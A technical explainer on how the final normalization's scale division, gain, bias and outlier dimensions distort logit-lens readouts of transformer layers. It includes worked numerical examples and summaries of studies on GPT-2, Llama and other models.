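# How Final Normalization and Outlier Dimensions Distort Logit-Lens Readouts

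## The logit lens and the parts of a transformer it uses

The logit lens is a method for inspecting a language model's intermediate results. A language model predicts the next word in a series of steps called layers, often a few dozen, and normally only the last layer's result goes through the components that turn numbers into words. The logit lens sends an earlier layer's result through those same components and lists the words that come out. It needs no training. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have used it since 2020 to trace how a prediction forms from layer to layer. However, the output components were trained only on final-layer results, so the words they produce for an earlier layer depend on the components as well as on that layer's result.

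### From text to token scores

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for all the steps from tokens to a prediction. An embedding matrix stores one vector for each token, and in the largest GPT-2 each vector has 1,600 numbers. The model looks up each token's vector, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the first value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position.

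Each layer reads the stream, computes an update and adds it. The update has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP), which works on one position at a time. Writing $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ for both parts together,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L.$$

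The notation leaves out the other positions that attention reads. Layers only add to the stream, so the last hidden state $h_L$ is the initial vector plus the sum of all the updates. A layer can remove something from the stream only by adding its negative.

After the last layer come the final normalization $N$ and the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalized state. Softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

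$$z = W_U\,N(h_L), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

In GPT-2 the unembedding is the embedding matrix transposed, so the same numbers serve at both ends. Other models learn a separate matrix.

### The final normalization

Two formulas for $N$ are in common use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older one, LayerNorm. For a state $h$ with $d$ coordinates it is

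$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \mu)^2},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The formula subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, the scale. It then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, the gain $\gamma$, and adds another, the normalization bias $\beta$. (Names vary: Phuong and Hutter use "scale" for $\gamma$.) Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean and divided by the root mean square instead:

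$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

RMSNorm usually has no bias. LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide by the same number when the coordinates of $h$ average zero. Multiplying $h$ by a positive constant changes neither output. Adding the same constant to every coordinate changes RMSNorm's output but not LayerNorm's. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the outputs of either formula lie on an ellipsoid, which for RMSNorm is centred at the origin and has a shape that depends only on $\gamma$. The final normalization therefore puts a middle-layer state on the same ellipsoid as the normalized final states, though possibly on a part that no final state reaches.

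Models also contain normalizations inside their layers, and their placement decides whether the lens fits. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared the original arrangement, post-norm, with the later pre-norm. Writing $f$ for one sublayer (attention or MLP), the main variants are:

| Placement | Update of the stream | Example |
|---|---|---|
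| Post-norm | $h \leftarrow N(h + f(h))$ | BERT |
| Pre-norm | $h \leftarrow h + f(N(h))$ | GPT-2 |
| Input and output of each sublayer | $h \leftarrow h + N(f(N(h)))$ | Gemma 2 |
| Output of each sublayer only | $h \leftarrow h + N(f(h))$ | OLMo 2 |

Papers use these labels differently. *LayerRoPE* (2026) classifies OLMo 2 as post-norm, while *Peri-LN* (2025) groups it with Gemma 2. The only distinction that matters for the logit lens is whether the model normalizes the running sum within its layers. A post-norm model does this twice per layer, so its final state is no longer a plain sum of updates. The other three arrangements leave the sum unnormalized until one final normalization brings it to a standard size just before the unembedding.

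### Setting the later updates to zero

For a model whose stream is a plain sum, the output logits are a function of the hidden state at any layer $\ell$ and of everything added after it:

$$z = W_U\,N\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big).$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, define the logit lens as what remains after setting all of the later updates to zero:

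$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,N(h_\ell).$$

At $\ell = L$ there are no later updates to remove, so the lens must reproduce the model's output exactly. This is a convenient test of an implementation, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) runs it for every prompt. A program that normalizes the last state twice, for example, also applies the gain twice and will generally fail. Passing the test provides no evidence about middle layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the Jacobian lens, a later method that first multiplies the state by an averaged derivative, also matches the model's output at the last layer. The two lenses can still differ at every earlier layer.

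The definition assumes that a middle layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output, which the architecture does not guarantee. It also replaces the missing layers' contribution with zero, a choice that Belrose and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the model may have come to depend on that vector, and the lens leaves it out.

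Post-norm models need a different construction. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) built one for Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose 15-layer post-norm transformer outputs moves instead of tokens. They set the later layers' updates to zero but kept those layers' normalizations, without the biases. When they had the readouts play chess against one another, the readout after the first layer had an Elo rating of 609, the one before the final layer 1670, and the full network 2268. The intermediate readouts therefore contained usable information about good moves, and the amount increased with depth.

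### From GPT-2 to the models where the lens failed

The idea appeared twice in 2020. In January, Kao, Wu and colleagues fed the hidden states of BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words, into its trained output layer (*BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, 2020). With unmasked sentences, most models reproduced more than 80% of the input tokens from their intermediate layers. BERT-large did much worse. Because it also has residual connections and LayerNorm, Kao and colleagues doubted that these alone could explain the effect.

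A few months later, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist made a similar observation on GPT-2 in the blog post *interpreting GPT* and named the method. The post shows the top token at each layer of the 48-layer GPT-2 as it processes the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes give nonsense, while later ones give words of the right kind and then better guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", a middle layer gives "oreceptor" before the model reaches the correct "oregressive". The readouts almost never resemble the input token, even after the first layer.

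*interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why the logit lens works. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the stream as it is, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. The post also cautions that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2, and still give meaningless readouts.

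The original logit-lens plots use hidden states "after layer norm, but before the learned point-wise transformation", that is, after division by the scale but before the gain and the normalization bias. This differs from the formula above, and the resulting readout need not match the model's output even at the last layer. A later section measures the effect of this omission. Short descriptions of the method are often even less precise. For example, the appendix of *The Latin Substrate* (2026) describes the lens as the unembedding followed by softmax and doesn't mention normalization.

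The method travelled badly. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried it on other models, including GPT-Neo, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI, and found that it extracted little of use there. The remedy was an extended lens that keeps the last layer and removes only those between it and the state:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}^{\mathrm{ext}}(h_\ell) = W_U\,N\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big).$$

The extended lens reproduces the model's output one layer earlier than the plain lens does, because the model itself computes $h_{L-1} + F_L(h_{L-1})$, so good agreement at that layer is guaranteed. At earlier layers, the extended lens only partly improved on the plain one. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

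They found a different failure in BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of the layers, the top token was often the input token itself. Both models predict the next token, so a readout that repeats the current one reveals little about the model's prediction. Repeating the input would be correct for BERT, whose output layer learns to restore the original text. The same formula gave early guesses in GPT-2 and mostly noise in GPT-Neo.

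Early and middle layers remain hard to read with the logit lens in newer models. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorted the top tokens by frequency and found that most early-layer readouts fall outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. Tens of thousands of tokens fall outside that set, so nearly random picks would look much the same. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) measured a decoding accuracy of about 5 to 8% in middle layers, compared with 30 to 36% when a trained linear map was added before the unembedding.

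Such failures make probability curves that start flat harder to interpret. In a 28-layer model, *Semantic Gravity Wells* found that a target word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21 and changed sharply after that. The paper takes the flat stretch to mean that the model had not yet settled on any token, but a lens that fails in those layers would produce the same curve.

### Errors in ranking and errors in confidence

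Four measures recur in work on lenses. The rank of a token is its place when the lens sorts the vocabulary by logit, with 1 at the top; *interpreting GPT* tracks the rank of the token that the model finally prefers. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the lens and the model have the same top token. Perplexity scores the lens against the actual text: it is the exponential of the average of $-\log q(\text{true next token})$, where $q$ is the lens's distribution, and lower is better. KL divergence compares the whole distribution with the model's final one, $p$:

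$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found the median lens distribution within 0.1 nats of the final one only in the last one to three layers of every model it tested, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-14B. KL divergence changes when $p$ and $q$ are swapped and does not obey the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance. Readers of *interpreting GPT* raised this objection to its claim that the input vanishes after one layer. When nostalgebraist measured divergence from the input instead of from the output, the jump remained but was far smaller.

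Belrose and colleagues also use KL divergence to measure bias. They average the lens's probabilities and the model's probabilities over a dataset, then compare the two averages. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model does, even if its predictions at individual positions differed from the model's. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models differed by 0.0068 bits, though one model was about 75 times the size of the other.

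These measures respond to two kinds of error. In a ranking error the lens puts tokens in the wrong order. In a confidence error the probabilities are too concentrated or too even, whether or not the order is right. Rank and top-1 agreement detect only the first kind. Perplexity and KL divergence respond to both and do not separate them, as a made-up vocabulary of three tokens shows:

| Readout | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities | Top token | KL divergence |
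|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | A | 0 |
| Lens, all logits five times too large | 10, 5, 0 | 0.993, 0.007, under 0.001 | A | 1.30 nats |
| Lens, A and B swapped | 1, 2, 0 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | B | 0.42 nats |

The first lens ranks every token correctly but still scores three times worse than the second, which puts the wrong token first. The first is better for finding which token a state makes most likely, while the second is better for measuring how settled the prediction is, because its probabilities are exactly as concentrated as the model's.

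In real networks too, a readout's ranking and its confidence can change separately. In Leela, Sandmann and colleagues found that the entropy of the readouts, a measure of how evenly they spread probability, stayed about constant across layers, but the order of the moves had almost no correlation with the final order until the last few layers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which uses the lens on fake-news detectors, computes confidence once over the full vocabulary and once over the two permitted answers, A and B. In middle layers the top token of the full vocabulary is often an ordinary word, so its probability doesn't measure confidence in either answer. How well the usual display reveals such cases depends on its design. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the convention as a grid that shows, for each layer and position, the top token and one number,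 which may be a probability, a rank or an entropy.

All of this takes the model's final output as the standard, but later layers compute further, so a correct account of a middle layer can differ from that output. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of chess puzzles that an intermediate readout solves and the full network gets wrong. Similarly, *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) reports that when a language model's prompt contains false examples, the last layers make its answers worse. The same paper compares the lens with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. If the lens finds the right answer in a state, a probe could find it too, but a probe can also succeed where the lens fails, so a poor lens readout does not show that the information is missing.

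Two properties of hidden states, outlier coordinates and anisotropy, matter for both kinds of error. An outlier coordinate has values far larger or more variable than those of other coordinates, either across tokens generally (a rogue dimension) or at a few positions such as the first (a massive activation). Anisotropy means that the hidden states of unrelated tokens tend to point in similar directions.

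## Division by the vector's size in the final normalization

The final normalization starts by dividing a hidden state by its scale, which for RMSNorm equals the state's length divided by $\sqrt d$. After the division, states from every layer have length $\sqrt d$. The same holds for LayerNorm after it subtracts the mean. The unembedding therefore receives only the state's direction. This helps the logit lens because middle-layer states are usually much shorter than final ones. However, it also makes every logit depend on every coordinate, including those that don't affect which token ranks first.

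### The scale as a temperature

Let $s(h)$ be the scale and $u_v$ the unembedding row of token $v$ with the gain multiplied in. For RMSNorm without a bias,

$$z_v = \frac{u_v \cdot h}{s(h)}, \qquad \frac{p_A}{p_B} = \exp\left(\frac{(u_A - u_B)\cdot h}{s(h)}\right).$$

The numerator $u_v \cdot h$ is the token's raw score. The normalization divides every raw score by the same positive scale, which changes the gaps between the logits but not their order. A softmax temperature $T$ has the same effect, because it divides all logits before softmax. Values of $T$ above 1 make the probabilities more even. If two states have the same raw scores but scales $s_1$ and $s_2$, the second state's readout is the first state's readout at temperature $s_2/s_1$.

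Enlarging a whole state leaves the readout as it was. The temperature rises when a state gets longer in directions that don't separate the tokens. Take a state with four coordinates, $h = (2,1,1,0)$, and set every gain to 1. Token A reads coordinate 1 and token B reads coordinate 2, so their raw scores are 2 and 1. The scale is $\sqrt{(4+1+1+0)/4} = 1.22$, the logits are 1.63 and 0.82, and A gets 69% of the probability that the two tokens share. The other rows of the table change only the fourth coordinate, which neither token reads:

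| State | Scale | Logits of A and B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1, 0) | 1.22 | 1.63, 0.82 | 69% |
| (2, 1, 1, 5) | 2.78 | 0.72, 0.36 | 59% |
| (2, 1, 1, 100) | 50.0 | 0.04, 0.02 | 50.5% |

A ranks first in every row, and its raw lead over B is always 1, but by the last row the readout gives A and B nearly equal probabilities. The last row's readout is the same as the first row's at a temperature of about 41.

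The effect is stronger with a full vocabulary. Suppose one token leads each of the other 50,256 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary by 10 logits, which gives it a probability of 30%. If the scale doubles, the lead shrinks to 5 logits and the probability falls to 0.3%, although the token still ranks first. If the normalization has a bias, the ranking can change as well, because the bias is not divided by the scale.

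### Growth of the residual stream

In a pre-norm model nothing shrinks the stream between layers, so it tends to grow. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple estimate of the resulting growth. If $L$ contributions are independent random vectors of length 1, their squared lengths add up on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_{l=1}^{L} c_l\Big\|^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\,\|c_l\|^2 = L.$$

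The sum of $L$ contributions is about $\sqrt L$ times as long as one contribution. After 64 contributions, the stream is about 8 times as long as any one of them, so the next contribution is only about an eighth of the stream's length. A later layer must produce a longer vector to have as much influence as an early one, which makes the stream longer still.

In trained models, the scale of pre-norm states grows faster with depth than the estimate implies. *Peri-LN* reports that their variance, which is the square of their scale, increases linearly with depth before training and exponentially after it. In post-norm models, the variance stays roughly constant. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that layers can produce such long outputs, even though weight decay penalizes large weights, because of the gains of the normalizations inside them.

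Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the lengths of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The stream grew rapidly across the layers, and the outputs grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the layers' contributions were steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, most steeply for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

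The stream's final size depends on the training recipe as well as the depth. *LayerRoPE* proposes scaling down each layer's input and scaling up its output. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, this made the final variance 4 times that of ordinary pre-norm. When the layers also normalized their outputs, the variance was 94 times that of ordinary pre-norm, so the scale was almost ten times as large. An opposing method, Layer-Norm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt l$, ended with less variance than ordinary pre-norm.

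Such differences are possible because the vector's size has little effect on the model's computation. Every layer of a pre-norm model normalizes its input, so it responds mostly to the direction of the residual stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes residual magnitude as "close to free in the forward direction", though magnitude affects the gradients that train the model.

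The scale also varies between positions in the same layer. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the first token's hidden state in GPT-2 Medium. At layer 3 its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600, and it is typically close to ten times as long as the states of other tokens. (A later section explains where such large values come from.)

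### Comparing probabilities across layers

The lens divides each state by that state's own scale, so growth alone does not distort it. What counts is how much of the growth lies in directions that separate tokens. This follows from rewriting the gap between two logits:

$$z_A - z_B = \sqrt d\,\|u_A - u_B\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $u_A - u_B$. The state's length has dropped out. A layer can thus lower the lens's confidence in A without adding any evidence against it, by writing a vector that the unembedding ignores. The second row of the table above is a case of this. If a still later layer removed the 5 again, A's share would return to 69%, and a plot of probability by layer would show the model growing more certain about A. The only thing that changed was a coordinate unrelated to A and B.

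One alternative is to divide every layer's state by the same number, such as the scale of the final state. Successive readouts then differ by exactly the logits that the intervening layer added, so a plot shows each layer's contribution. However, the early states are short, so dividing them by the large final scale would make their probabilities nearly uniform. A common scale is better for adding up contributions, while the usual separate scales show what the model would output if it stopped at each layer. The two methods can therefore give different confidence values for the same layer.

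In models that use RMSNorm without a bias, dividing by the vector's size does not change the ranking of tokens. Csordás and colleagues applied the lens to Llama 3.1 70B and reported both its KL divergence from the final prediction and the overlap between the two sets of top-five tokens. KL divergence fell and overlap rose from about the same depth, near the middle, where the layers' relative contributions drop. Llama uses RMSNorm, so a change of temperature could affect the KL divergence but not the overlap, and the ranking must therefore have moved toward the final one. The two curves do not show how much of the fall in KL divergence came from this change in ranking and how much came from the scale.

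Comparability matters in practice because recent methods use lens probabilities as measurements. *TriLens* (2026) uses the entropy of lens readouts to detect hallucinations, or false statements in a model's output. At every layer, it computes separate entropies for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, each after the final normalization. This normalization gives an attention output the same size as the residual stream, even if it was originally one-fiftieth as large. A low entropy therefore shows that the vector points clearly toward a few tokens, but the vector may still have little effect on the model's prediction. The entropies may still be useful for detection, since a detector only needs numbers that differ between true and false statements. Interpreting them as the certainty of each part of the model requires more evidence.

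### Frozen and recomputed scale

The same division complicates the question of how much a single attention head or neuron contributes to a logit. The final state $r$ is a sum of component outputs $c_i$, and its squared scale contains the dot product of every pair:

$$s(r)^2 = \frac1d \sum_i \sum_j c_i \cdot c_j.$$

If one component's output changes, the scale changes, and with it the contribution of every other component.

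Direct logit attribution avoids this by freezing the scale at its value for the complete state. It credits component $c$ with $u_v\cdot c / s(r)$, and these credits add up exactly to the logit. The true direct effect is the change in the logit after subtracting $c$ from the final state and recomputing the scale. (It leaves out any effect of $c$ on later layers.) For RMSNorm,

$$\mathrm{DLA}_v(c) = \frac{u_v\cdot c}{s(r)}, \qquad \mathrm{DE}_v(c) = \frac{u_v\cdot r}{s(r)} - \frac{u_v\cdot(r-c)}{s(r-c)}.$$

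Either direct logit attribution or the direct effect can be zero when the other is not. Suppose that in the earlier example one component wrote the value 100 into the fourth coordinate. Neither token's unembedding vector uses that coordinate, so direct logit attribution assigns the component zero for both tokens, but its direct effect is −1.59 on A's logit and −0.80 on B's. Conversely, if a component is exactly half of the final state, removing it leaves the direction unchanged and has no effect on the logits, yet direct logit attribution assigns it half of every logit.

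It would be natural to expect the error to vanish for small components, but it doesn't. To first order in $c$,

$$\mathrm{DE}_v(c) \approx \mathrm{DLA}_v(c) - z_v\,\frac{c\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}.$$

Both terms shrink in proportion to $c$, so their ratio stays the same. The correction removes the part of $c$ that only makes the final state longer, so it disappears only if $c$ is perpendicular to that state.

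Two studies of GPT-2 Small checked the approximation and reached rather different conclusions. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", after which the model favours years above 32. They identified each component's role by multiplying its output by the unembedding, without normalization. In an appendix, they tested whether omitting normalization had misled them. They changed the input to the direct paths from the three most important neurons of one MLP to the logits, so that the start year ended in 01, and subtracted the new logits from the old ones. Both sets of logits had passed through the real normalization.

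The pattern across years was essentially the same as before, and only the magnitudes differed. Changing the ten most important neurons together also matched the sum of their individual effects. The first-order formula suggests why the pattern changed so little. The correction is a constant times $z_v$, so it shifts tokens with similar logits by similar amounts and largely preserves the differences between them. The check supports conclusions about which years a neuron favours over others, but not about how strongly it favours them.

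Baroni and colleagues measured the size of the error instead. For every attention head they compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average absolute difference by the average absolute direct effect:

| GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
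| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

An error half the size of the true effect is too large for comparing heads with similar credits. But this figure probably overstates the error in the probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but a measure based on one token's logit includes that shift as error. This may also be why Hanna and colleagues, who compared years with one another, found so few problems.

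### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The zero in the last row follows from algebra. Baroni and colleagues replaced each state's standard deviation with one fixed number, an average over tokens, so subtracting a component removes exactly its own term from each logit. Replacing the standard deviation in all normalizations at once ruins the model, so they did it one normalization at a time, fine-tuning after each and leaving the final normalization until last. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered text collection, the final loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model.

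In a model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, a lens would multiply the states of all layers by the same matrix, so the difference between successive readouts would be exactly what the layer between them contributed to the logits. But the fine-tuned model's internals are similar to the original's, not identical, so a finding about one model has to be checked in the other. Removing LayerNorm also failed to improve attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping one internal state for another. Other nonlinear parts of the network are apparently the main source of error in that method.

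As a side effect of the removal, the new models were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first gap as 0.0019, which is outside its reported interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) The largest model's average loss on the unfiltered version of the text collection was 130, compared with about 2.5 for its fine-tuned counterpart. A very small number of sequences caused the high average, and the median loss was nearly normal. Ordinary normalization limits the logits because no state can be longer than $\sqrt d$ after the division. A fixed divisor sets no such limit, which may explain the extreme losses.

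### Neurons that regulate confidence

Trained models use the scale to adjust their confidence. Earlier work had found neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 with unusually large output weights but hardly any effect on the relative logits of tokens. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so such neurons should serve some purpose. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that these "entropy neurons" act through the final normalization.

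Their explanation starts from the unembedding. They decomposed GPT-2 Small's matrix into 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value that gives the strength of its effect on the logits. From about the 755th direction on, the values drop close to zero. The unembedding thus barely reads about a dozen directions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these. Their output has the same role as the fourth coordinate in the example. If a neuron adds a vector of length $a$ in an unread direction, perpendicular to the state $h$, all logits shrink by the factor

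$$\frac{s(h)}{s(h')} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + a^2/\|h\|^2}}.$$

The added vector must be about half as long as the state to cut the logits by 10%, which helps explain the large weights.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and recorded the change in the model's loss, once with the scale recomputed and once with it frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases freezing the scale removed most of the effect. Direct logit attribution, which always freezes the scale, would have missed these neurons. Consistent with this, Baroni and colleagues found that the three strongest entropy neurons of GPT-2 Medium affected the loss in the original model but had no effect after LayerNorm was removed. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened them, for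 reasons that remain unclear.

One neuron in GPT-2 Small is especially active on repeated text, where the next token is easy to predict. Stolfo and colleagues showed the model a 100-token passage twice and capped this neuron's activation at its average during the second copy. The entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

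The same kind of neuron exists in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. A second kind, called token frequency neurons, regulates confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is, which can also change the ranking. A change in confidence between two layers is therefore not necessarily caused by the scale.

Evidence from newer models is less direct. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), whose experiments include Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, reports a strong positive correlation between the length of hidden states in the last quarter of the layers and the entropy of the final output. This is consistent with the temperature mechanism, but difficult text could independently cause both longer states and less certain predictions. Length by itself cannot raise the entropy, because the normalization cancels it.

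Entropy neurons sit in the last layer, so a lens applied to any earlier layer misses their effect. On repeated text, the readout just before the last layer may be much more confident than the model's output, even if the two rank all tokens identically. The drop in confidence does not show that the last layer added evidence against the top token.

### Vectors close to zero

The division gives all states the same size, except very short ones. Implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so LayerNorm divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$. When the vector is very short, $\epsilon$ is the larger term under the root, and the result of the division is close to zero. This leaves only the normalization bias $\beta$, so the top tokens in the lens readout are those to which $\beta$ gives the highest logits. For RMSNorm without a bias, the output approaches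 zero and the token probabilities become uniform.

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, ran into this problem when they applied the lens to gradients, the vectors that determine how training changes a model's weights. They edited GPT-2 Medium so that it would complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris", and read out the gradient's vectors from the MLP of layer 14. In the table, the lengths and tokens are theirs. The middle column follows from this divisor, with 1,024 coordinates of mean zero and GPT-2's $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$:

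| Length of the vector | Size after division, relative to the standard size | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.212 | 99.7% | Paris, Paris, Marse |
| 0.033 | 31% | ufact, Gerr, sheriff |
| 0.001 | 1% | comma, the, and |
| 0 | 0% | comma, the, and |

The shortest vectors give the same top tokens as a vector of zeros, so the readout contains no information about them. A reader who saw only the tokens might think these vectors represent common words.

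As a remedy, Katz and colleagues rescale each vector to a standard length before applying the lens. More of the readouts then involved "Paris", and fewer showed unrelated fragments such as "VIDIA". But rescaling also makes a vector that would hardly change the weights look as important as one that would change them a lot, so they colour each cell in their plots by the vector's original length. Hidden states, with lengths in the hundreds in GPT-2 Medium, are far too long for $\epsilon$ to matter. It is more likely to matter for gradients, individual weight vectors and the outputs of nearly inactive components.

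## The final normalization's gain and bias

Besides dividing by the scale, the final normalization applies a learned gain and a learned bias. Both can change which token ranks first.

### The effective output matrix

Let $\hat h$ be the state after the division by the scale and, in LayerNorm, the subtraction of the mean. The logits are

$$z = W_U(\gamma \odot \hat h + \beta) = W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\hat h + W_U\beta,$$

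where $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ has the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product $W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ is the effective output matrix. It equals the unembedding with column $i$ multiplied by $\gamma_i$, and its rows are the vectors $u_v$ of the previous section.

The example there set every gain to 1. Now keep the state $h = (2,1,1,0)$, but let $\gamma = (0.5, 2, 1, 0.01)$. The scale is still 1.22 and the normalized state is $(1.63, 0.82, 0.82, 0)$. Token A reads the first coordinate, so its logit falls to 0.82. Token B reads the second, so its logit rises to 1.63, and B now wins:

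| Readout | Logits of A and B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Gain left out | 1.63, 0.82 | 69% |
| Gain applied | 0.82, 1.63 | 31% |
| Gain applied twice | 0.41, 3.27 | 5% |

The original logit-lens plots left the gain out, as in the first row. The last row results from a programming error, where the program applies the gain to a matrix that already contains it. The fourth gain, 0.01, has no effect here because the fourth coordinate is zero. In general, a tiny gain nearly removes a coordinate from the logits, but the coordinate still counts toward the scale because the division happens before the gain is applied.

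With $w_v$ for the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $v$, and leaving the bias aside, the gap between two logits is

$$z_A - z_B = \sum_i \gamma_i\,(w_{A,i} - w_{B,i})\,\hat h_i.$$

The gain multiplies each term by its own factor, so, unlike the scale, it can change the sign of the sum. It is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if it is positive and the same for every coordinate.

### Rescaling the gain against the unembedding

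A gain has no meaning apart from the column of the unembedding that it multiplies. Take any vector $c$ without zero entries. A model with gain $c \odot \gamma$, bias $c \odot \beta$ and unembedding $W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(c)^{-1}$ computes the same logits for every input, because $c$ cancels:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(c)^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(c \odot \gamma) = W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma).$$

In the example, one could set all gains to 1 and compute A's logit from half of the first coordinate and B's from twice the second. A lens without the gain would rank A first in the original model and B first in the rewritten one, although the two models' outputs are identical. Its ranking therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice between storing the scaling in the gain and storing it in the unembedding. (GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the rewritten model would need a separate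 copy for the output.) The same argument applies to similarity measures, and a later section covers gain weighting as a correction for them.

### Folding and centring

Some interpretability software folds the final normalization's gains into the unembedding matrix, replacing $W_U$ with $W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ and setting the gains to 1. TransformerLens, a common library for inspecting language models, does this by default, so its $W_U$ can differ from the one in the released weights.

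Another conversion, centring over the vocabulary, subtracts the average row of the matrix from every row. This shifts all logits for a given state equally, so the probabilities stay the same. LayerNorm models also allow centring each row over its coordinates, because the normalized state's coordinates average zero, so adding a constant to every coordinate of a row doesn't change the logits. This step has to come after folding, because the gain can change a row's average. The row $(1,-1,0,0)$ averages zero, but the example's gain turns it into $(0.5,-2,0,0)$, which no longer averages zero.

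Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, combined all of these steps in one matrix:

$$W = C\,W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,R.$$

Here $C$ subtracts the mean over the vocabulary, and $R$ restricts LayerNorm states to the $(d-1)$-dimensional subspace of vectors whose coordinates average zero. $R$ changes nothing for RMSNorm. Pythia-1B uses LayerNorm with 2,048 coordinates, so its matrix has 50,304 rows and 2,047 columns.

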